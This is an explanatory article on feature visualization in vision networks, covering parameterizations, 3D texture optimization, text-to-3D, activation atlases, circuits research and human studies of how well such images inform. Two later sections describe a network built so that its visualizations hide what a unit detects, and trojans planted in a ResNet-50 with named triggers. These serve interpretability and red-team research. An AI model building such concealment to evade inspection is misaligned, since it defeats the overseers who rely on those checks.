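Adding an opacity α between 0 and 1 to each pixel can make the distinction visible. The classifier accepts only ordinary color images, so the method first blends the picture with a background:

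O = α · I + (1 − α) · B

where I is the picture's color and B is the background's. A fixed black background would not work, because a transparent pixel would simply be another way to make black. The method therefore draws a new random background at every step. A pixel can then become transparent without much loss only if the neuron responds about equally well to whatever appears there.

Mordvintsev and his coauthors tried photographs and several kinds of noise as backgrounds and found no meaningful difference, as long as the backgrounds were random enough. A background optimized to work against the neuron did no better than random noise, though they had expected it to show more sharply which parts of the image had to be opaque. It also seemed to make areas around the object opaque, as a shield against the background.

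Random backgrounds alone are not enough. A fully opaque picture gives the optimizer control over every pixel, so the opacity would rise to 1 everywhere. The article therefore multiplies the original objective f by the average transparency:

f_new = f · (1 − m)

where m is the mean opacity. Raising m now has a price, which grows as the picture fills up. For a small rise, f must grow by a fraction equal to the rise divided by 1 − m. At a mean opacity of 0.5, one percentage point of extra opacity has to raise f by about 2%. At 0.9 it has to raise f by about 10%, or 11% if one calculates the whole step exactly. Details that add little to the activation therefore disappear first.

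This works only if f is positive. If f is negative, a smaller factor raises the product toward zero, so the new objective rewards opacity. Some of the published code avoids the problem by subtracting a penalty that grows as the mean opacity moves away from 0.25.

For a single neuron, the result is a patch that fades out where the content stops mattering, so it shows the pattern's extent as well as its appearance. The patch's edge depends on the canvas size as well as the neuron. On a larger canvas, the same patch takes up a smaller share of the image, so each additional opaque pixel is penalized less and the patch can spread. MACO's mask serves a similar purpose but doesn't require optimizing an opacity channel.

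### Painting the surface of a 3D object

3D graphics programs usually store a shape as a mesh of connected triangles and its colors as a flat image called the texture. UV mapping connects the two by assigning each corner of each triangle a position (u, v) in the texture. This requires cutting the surface into patches and laying them flat, as with a paper model.

Points that are next to each other on the object may lie far apart in the flat image used as its texture. If that image is optimized in the usual way, patterns break off at the cuts and leave visible seams. The patterns also vary in direction and size across the object, because the patches have their own orientations and scales.

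*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* optimizes the texture through pictures of the finished object. Each step works as follows:

1. Choose a random camera position, with the camera pointed at the object's center.
2. Render the object with the current texture.
3. Pass the picture to the classifier and calculate the gradient for each pixel.
4. Use the UV coordinates of each pixel to carry its gradient back to the texture, and update the texture.

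The last two steps need no special renderer. For a given view, each screen pixel shows a known point of the texture. The code calculates the pixel as a weighted average of the four nearest texture values, so the gradient returns to those four values with the same weights. The texture uses the decorrelated Fourier parameterization.

Because a single view can show both sides of a cut, the optimizer makes the pattern continue across it, and the seams disappear. Patterns also get a consistent orientation. The texture can have a very high resolution because its resolution does not depend on the number of triangles. Areas that are not visible from any camera position keep their initial random colors.

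The method leaves the shape unchanged. Mordvintsev and his coauthors suggested optimizing the positions of the mesh's corners as a next step, and *Beyond Pixels* (2025) does this for neuroscience. It optimizes an object's mesh, texture and pose to excite computer models of neurons in V4, an area of the macaque visual cortex that responds to curvature and 3D shape, among other things. The objects strongly activated the model neurons and resembled the flat images that other methods had found for the same neurons. Converting those flat images into 3D did not give meaningful shapes.

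### Style transfer with a memory

For style transfer, each step renders the object twice from the same random position, once with its original texture and once with the new one. The first render supplies the content, and a painting supplies the style through its Gram matrices.

A difficulty arises because each step judges one view in isolation. If the style is Van Gogh's "Starry Night", the optimizer tries to fit all of the painting's elements into every view, and stars appear everywhere. The remedy is to compare the painting with a moving average of the Gram matrices from recent views:

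Ḡ ← 0.95 Ḡ + 0.05 G

where G comes from the current view. Suppose that one entry is 10 for the painting, 11 on average for recent views and 2 for the current view. Judged alone, the current view needs much more of that feature. The updated average is 10.55, slightly above the target, so the optimizer adds none.

G contributes only 5% of the average, so it would receive only 5% of the gradient. The code therefore uses the average to calculate the loss but passes the full gradient to G. Rendering many views at every step would also work, but it takes more memory. With the moving average, a single consumer graphics card can handle images of more than 10 million pixels.

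On the Stanford Bunny, a standard test model, the fur takes on Van Gogh's brushstrokes but keeps a warm orange tone from the original texture. The eyes become star-like swirls and stay in the right place. The team also 3D-printed a bunny in the style of a Fernand Léger picture. As with flat style transfer, the evidence consists of examples, without measurements or viewer comparisons.

### From textures to text-to-3D

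*DreamFusion* (Poole, Jain and colleagues, 2022) adopted the term "differentiable image parameterization" for a method that makes 3D objects from a text description. The paper cites the 2018 article and writes the parameterization as x = g(θ), where θ contains the weights of a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that maps each point in space to a color and a density. A NeRF is close to a CPPN with a third coordinate, plus a renderer that adds up the colors along each line of sight.

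The objective comes from Imagen, a diffusion model that generates images from text. Such a model learns to predict the noise in a noisy image. At each step, DreamFusion renders the scene from a random camera position, adds known noise ε, and asks for Imagen's prediction ε̂, given the text. If the rendering already fits the text well, the prediction is close to ε on average. Otherwise the difference indicates how to change the image, and the chain rule carries it back to the NeRF:

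∇θ = E[w(t) (ε̂ − ε) ∂x/∂θ]

Here E is an average over random noise and noise levels t, and w(t) is a weight for each level. The full gradient of the usual diffusion loss also includes a factor for how the image affects Imagen's prediction. Poole and colleagues dropped this factor because it takes a lot of computation and is poorly conditioned at low noise. The shortened formula, called score distillation sampling, worked better. Generating one object takes 15,000 steps, or about an hour and a half on a machine with four TPU chips.

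Here the shape can change, unlike the bunny's, and many shapes look the same from a given angle. A flat board with a squirrel painted on it can match the text as well as a solid squirrel. To discourage this, Poole and colleagues sometimes render the object in plain white under a lamp, so that only its shape is visible, and add words such as "back view" to the text. Without these measures, a bulldog came out flat and with several faces, although this simpler version scored best on unshaded color pictures. The full method still painted some scenes onto a flat surface. Its results also tended to be too smooth and too saturated, and different random starts gave nearly the same object.

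Later work has changed both halves of the method. Some systems keep the diffusion objective but replace the NeRF with a cloud of soft colored blobs (3D Gaussian splatting). *Efficient 3D Content Reconstruction and Generation* (2026) credits this change with faster optimization. Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) changed the objective in *Dive3D* to get more variety. They trace the repetitive results to the Kullback–Leibler divergence behind score distillation, which penalizes unlikely images but hardly penalizes leaving out likely ones, so an optimizer can settle on a single plausible object. Their replacement compares the gradients of the two probability distributions. For the prompt "a pirate ship in the sky", it gave ships with more varied shapes, lighting and backgrounds than ProlificDreamer, an earlier method. Dive3D also adds a reward for images that people prefer, so its higher quality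 scores do not come from the new divergence alone.

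## Feature visualization in circuits research, and how well the pictures inform

After 2018, Olah and several coauthors turned from studying single neurons to studying how neurons work together. They kept using optimized images, and other researchers began to test how much people learn from these images.

### A map of a layer

A network rarely uses a neuron alone, so Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, made optimized images of typical combinations. An activation atlas is a map of such images for one layer of InceptionV1. They built it in four steps:

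1. Run a million ImageNet photographs through the network and, for each one, record the activations of all the layer's channels at one random position.
2. Arrange the million lists of activations on a flat map with UMAP, an algorithm that places similar data points near each other.
3. Lay a grid over the map and average the activations in each cell.
4. Optimize an image for each average, and label it with the class that the average most supports.

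The usual objective for a combination of neurons v is the dot product h · v, where h is the list of activations that the image produces. Carter and colleagues multiplied it by a power of the cosine similarity, which measures how closely the directions of h and v agree. Suppose v is (1, 0), so only the first of two neurons should be active. Activations of (4, 4) have a dot product of 4, while activations of (3, 0) have only 3, so (4, 4) scores higher even though its second neuron is as active as its first. Multiplying once by the cosine similarities, about 0.71 and 1, changes the scores to 2.8 and 3, so (3, 0) scores higher.

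The finished atlas groups similar content together, such as fur, water or printed text. Carter and colleagues also used it to predict the network's mistakes. When they compared the classes "grey whale" and "great white shark", they found an image that seemed to combine a shark's teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching of a baseball. They pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer became "great white shark". They then tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs. The patches produced the intended wrong class about 40% of the time, or about half the time when placed in the best corner and at the best size.

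Predicting a mistake and then producing it is stronger evidence than an appealing picture. But the class labels on the map also pointed to baseballs, so the prediction did not come from the images alone. Carter and colleagues tested only one network and acknowledged that not every comparison reveals such a patch. Patches optimized directly to fool a network work far more reliably.

### From features to circuits

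Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed studying networks as biologists study cells, by examining individual neurons and the connections between them. They made three deliberately speculative claims: that networks consist of features people can understand, that weights join these features into understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. A feature here is a direction in a layer's activations, often a single neuron. A circuit is a group of features and the weights that join them.

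The first example in "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" is a family of neurons that detect curves. The optimized images reliably show curves, but they supply only one of the paper's seven arguments that the neurons are curve detectors. The others draw on photographs, artificial curves, rotated photographs, the weights that build the detectors, the features in later layers that use them, and a copy of the detectors with weights set by hand.

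*Curve Detectors* (2020), by Nick Cammarata and colleagues, explains that the images are not enough because they show what activates a neuron most strongly, and the neuron might respond to something else when weakly active. Cammarata therefore sorted more than 800 photographs for one neuron by hand, without seeing its activations. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activation across the dataset. The team attributes the rest to labeling errors and noisy images, and found subtle curves in many photographs that Cammarata had labeled as unrelated.

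Photographs can also be misleading. Plain drawings of curves raised this neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average, but many of the photographs that activated it most strongly showed clocks. Someone who saw only those photographs could mistake it for a clock detector, which would not explain its response to the drawings. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the researchers set the weights of a small network by hand, and its neurons responded to drawn curves much as the original neurons did.

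The 2018 article had little visible influence on this work. For the activation atlases, Carter and colleagues used the 2017 recipe, especially its random transformations, and did not cite the 2018 article. The closest parallel is in *Curve Detectors*, where the team made some images grayscale and transparent to show which parts of a photograph had influenced a neuron.

### High-low frequency detectors, step by step

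In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) studied a less intuitive feature. In mixed3a, an early layer of InceptionV1, they found fifteen channels, which they call neurons, that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. They cite the 2017 article for their optimized images but do not name a parameterization.

The optimized images suggested what the neurons detect, since all of them show a fine pattern next to a smooth area, even when the objective rewards differences between the images. Schubert and colleagues argue that this establishes a causal link, because the optimization changed pixels from the initial noise only to increase the activation. Their claim is too strong for Lucid's default parameterization, in which each Fourier coefficient affects the whole image. A pixel can change just because it lies on a wave that increases the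 activation through its effect on other pixels. Schubert and colleagues themselves suspect that some patterns along the boundary lie outside the area that affects the neuron.

Photographs showed where the contrast occurs in practice. One neuron responded to the metal lattice of a microphone and the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, both against blurred backgrounds. It also responded to watermark text, where no object ends, so it does not detect only object boundaries.

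For a more systematic test, the team generated artificial patterns, varying the orientation and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and together the neurons covered all 360 degrees.

None of this explains how the network computes the feature, so Schubert and colleagues examined the weights from the preceding layers. The strongest inputs fell into two groups, one that responds to fine patterns and one that responds to coarse ones. All the detectors use the same two groups but arrange them differently in space. To separate the groups, the team used a form of non-negative matrix factorization, which splits a table of weights into a few simple parts. A made-up detector with four inputs illustrates the idea:

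| Input | Weight on the left | Weight on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Fine pattern A | 2 | −2 |
| Fine pattern B | 1 | −1 |
| Coarse pattern A | −2 | 2 |
| Coarse pattern B | −1 | 1 |

The method describes the fine inputs by their strengths (2, 1) and a shared layout (+1, −1), and the coarse inputs by the same strengths and the opposite layout. Because strengths cannot be negative, the method cannot merge the two groups. In the real network, the two layouts are also nearly mirror images. The analysis is approximate because it leaves out the nonlinear steps between layers.

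The weights may also explain why the pictures show only greens and magentas on the finely patterned side. The group of fine-pattern inputs responds slightly to bright greens and magentas, so the colors may have little to do with the contrast.

In the next layer, the detectors mainly help find the edges of objects. Of the twenty neurons with the strongest connections to them, eight help detect boundaries. Schubert and colleagues found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always about 30% of the way through the network.

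### Testing the pictures on people

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether optimized images help people predict what a channel responds to. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that produced very low activation. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel strongly. The example images were either photographs or optimized images made in Lucid with the 2017 settings.

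Ten people with experience of such networks answered questions about 45 channels. They were right 82% of the time with optimized images and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people and 80 channels, accuracy in the same format was 72% with optimized images and 91% with photographs. When people saw only one strongly activating example, accuracy fell to about 65% for an optimized image and 73% for a photograph.

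Expertise made no significant difference. The results also did not differ significantly between random channels and channels picked because their images looked easy to interpret, so the finding does not seem to depend on a few bad examples.

One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage because the questions were also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mostly want to explain how networks respond to natural images. This is a good reply if the goal is prediction, but the main argument for optimized images was that they separate what causes a channel to activate from what merely appears alongside it. Someone could pass this test by matching backgrounds, without knowing which part of the photograph matters. The new photographs also came from the extremes of each channel's range, which made the task easier than predicting ordinary activations.

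Comments from reviewers and audiences led Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues to test directly whether feature visualizations help people understand what causes a channel to activate. Their follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), used a task similar to the later one by Fel and colleagues. Participants saw copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part. People who know what activates a channel should be able to tell which copy activates it more.

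Zimmermann and colleagues recruited 323 crowdworkers and compared five conditions, with 50 participants in each. People who saw no examples were right 60% of the time. Optimized images raised this to 67%, but photographs, a mix of both, and photographs with all but the most important area blurred did about as well. Always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered would have been right 63% of the time. The two lead researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the crowdworkers, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the small differences.

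The study therefore found no special advantage for optimized images in finding causes. But all the squares were the same size, which limited how precisely they could cover a feature, and some channels were much easier than others. The result also concerns what people got from the images, and an image can contain the right cause without making it obvious.

### Pictures that mislead

An optimized image could also be clear but misrepresent what a unit detects. To show this, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a network in which they wanted a unit to respond to feathers in photographs but look like a donut detector in feature visualization.

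They added a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimized image. Let F be the activation of the feather unit and D that of the donut unit. The new unit A then computes, in effect,

A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the ReLU sets the donut term to zero and A equals F. During feature visualization, E is 0, so the feather term vanishes and A equals D. The optimizer then follows the gradient toward a donut.

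Geirhos and colleagues did this for the whole last layer of InceptionV1, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, they made the feature visualizations of all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. Feature visualization is therefore not a reliable way to inspect a network whose developer may have something to hide. But there is no reason to expect such circuits in ordinary networks, so these results do not show that the images from those networks are misleading.

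In ordinary networks, Geirhos and colleagues compared each layer's activations for photographs and optimized images of the same class. A similarity score of 1 means that an optimized image is as similar to photographs of its class as those photographs are to one another, and 0 means that it is no more similar than photographs of another class. The similarity score stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of InceptionV1 and rose only in the last third. Optimized images therefore produce a high class score largely through different activations from those that photographs produce.

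This is a serious problem for class visualizations, but Geirhos and colleagues tested only the last layer. A curve detector is a few layers from the input, so an image has far fewer unusual ways to activate it.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing a function's highest and lowest points guarantees almost nothing about its other values. If activations lie between 0 and 1, guessing 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. For a general neural network, no method that uses only the two extreme images and their activations can guarantee a smaller error, because another network could have the same extremes and behave differently everywhere else. The images may still be informative in most real cases, since the proof only rules out a guarantee. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the images to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm those hypotheses. The study of high-low frequency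 detectors followed this approach.

### Searching for planted faults

Photographs are less useful when the feature of interest is missing from the dataset. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this situation by planting twelve trojans in a ResNet-50. Trojans are hidden faults that make a network misclassify images with a particular trigger. For example, a small picture of a smiley made the network classify an image as a bullfrog, and a fork anywhere in a photograph could make it classify the photograph as a cicada. Other triggers were visual styles, such as the texture of jellybeans.

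They then used nine methods to generate images that might reveal the triggers. For feature visualization, they compared the Fourier and CPPN parameterizations, and optimized images to activate either the output neuron for the wrong class or ten neurons in the layer before it. 1,000 people, 100 for each method and 100 for all methods combined, tried to identify each trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

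CPPN images of the output neuron were among the best on average, while Fourier images were among the worst. No single method helped people succeed more than half the time, and none worked for style triggers. Images of the earlier neurons were less useful than images of the output neuron, probably because a network uses many neurons at once to detect a trigger.

Some runs of the off-the-shelf code failed and produced only gray images. These failures affected both parameterizations, but only for the earlier neurons, so they do not explain why CPPNs did better on the output neuron. Casper and colleagues did not investigate the reason, but a CPPN's tendency to produce smooth, connected shapes may have made objects easier to recognize.

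The experiment supports the central point of the 2018 article, since the parameterization changed how much people could learn from images optimized for the same objective. But twelve trojans in one network are a small sample, and the answers depended partly on which wrong options people saw. Planted faults also tend to be unusually strong associations, so naturally occurring faults may be harder to find.

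### Neurons, dictionaries and text

All these methods need something to visualize, and a single neuron may be the wrong choice. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert raised this doubt in *Feature Visualization* (2017), where they found that random combinations of neurons often gave interpretable images too, though less often than single neurons. Olah and colleagues later described a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons make circuits hard to interpret, because if two connected neurons each respond to five different things, the weight between them could stand for 25 relationships.

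One response is to learn better units with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied this method to the network from the Circuits articles and found curve detectors for orientations between those of the known neurons. The evidence included drawn curves like those Cammarata and colleagues had used.

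Researchers also use such dictionaries to study language models, where optimized inputs are much harder to make. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and a model represents each token as a list of numbers. Adjusting these numbers with a gradient usually produces a list that matches no token. Letting θ describe a mixture of tokens makes g differentiable, but the best input might then be 60% "cat" and 40% "Tuesday", and replacing it with "cat" could lose most of the activation. Collecting the passages of real text that activate a feature most is often simpler.

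Work on vision models in 2025 and 2026 often does the same with patches of photographs. One likely reason is that patches take less computation. A dictionary can have tens of thousands of features, and each optimized image takes hundreds or thousands of steps, while a single pass over a dataset finds the top patches for every feature. The patches still have the weakness that made a curve detector look like a clock detector.
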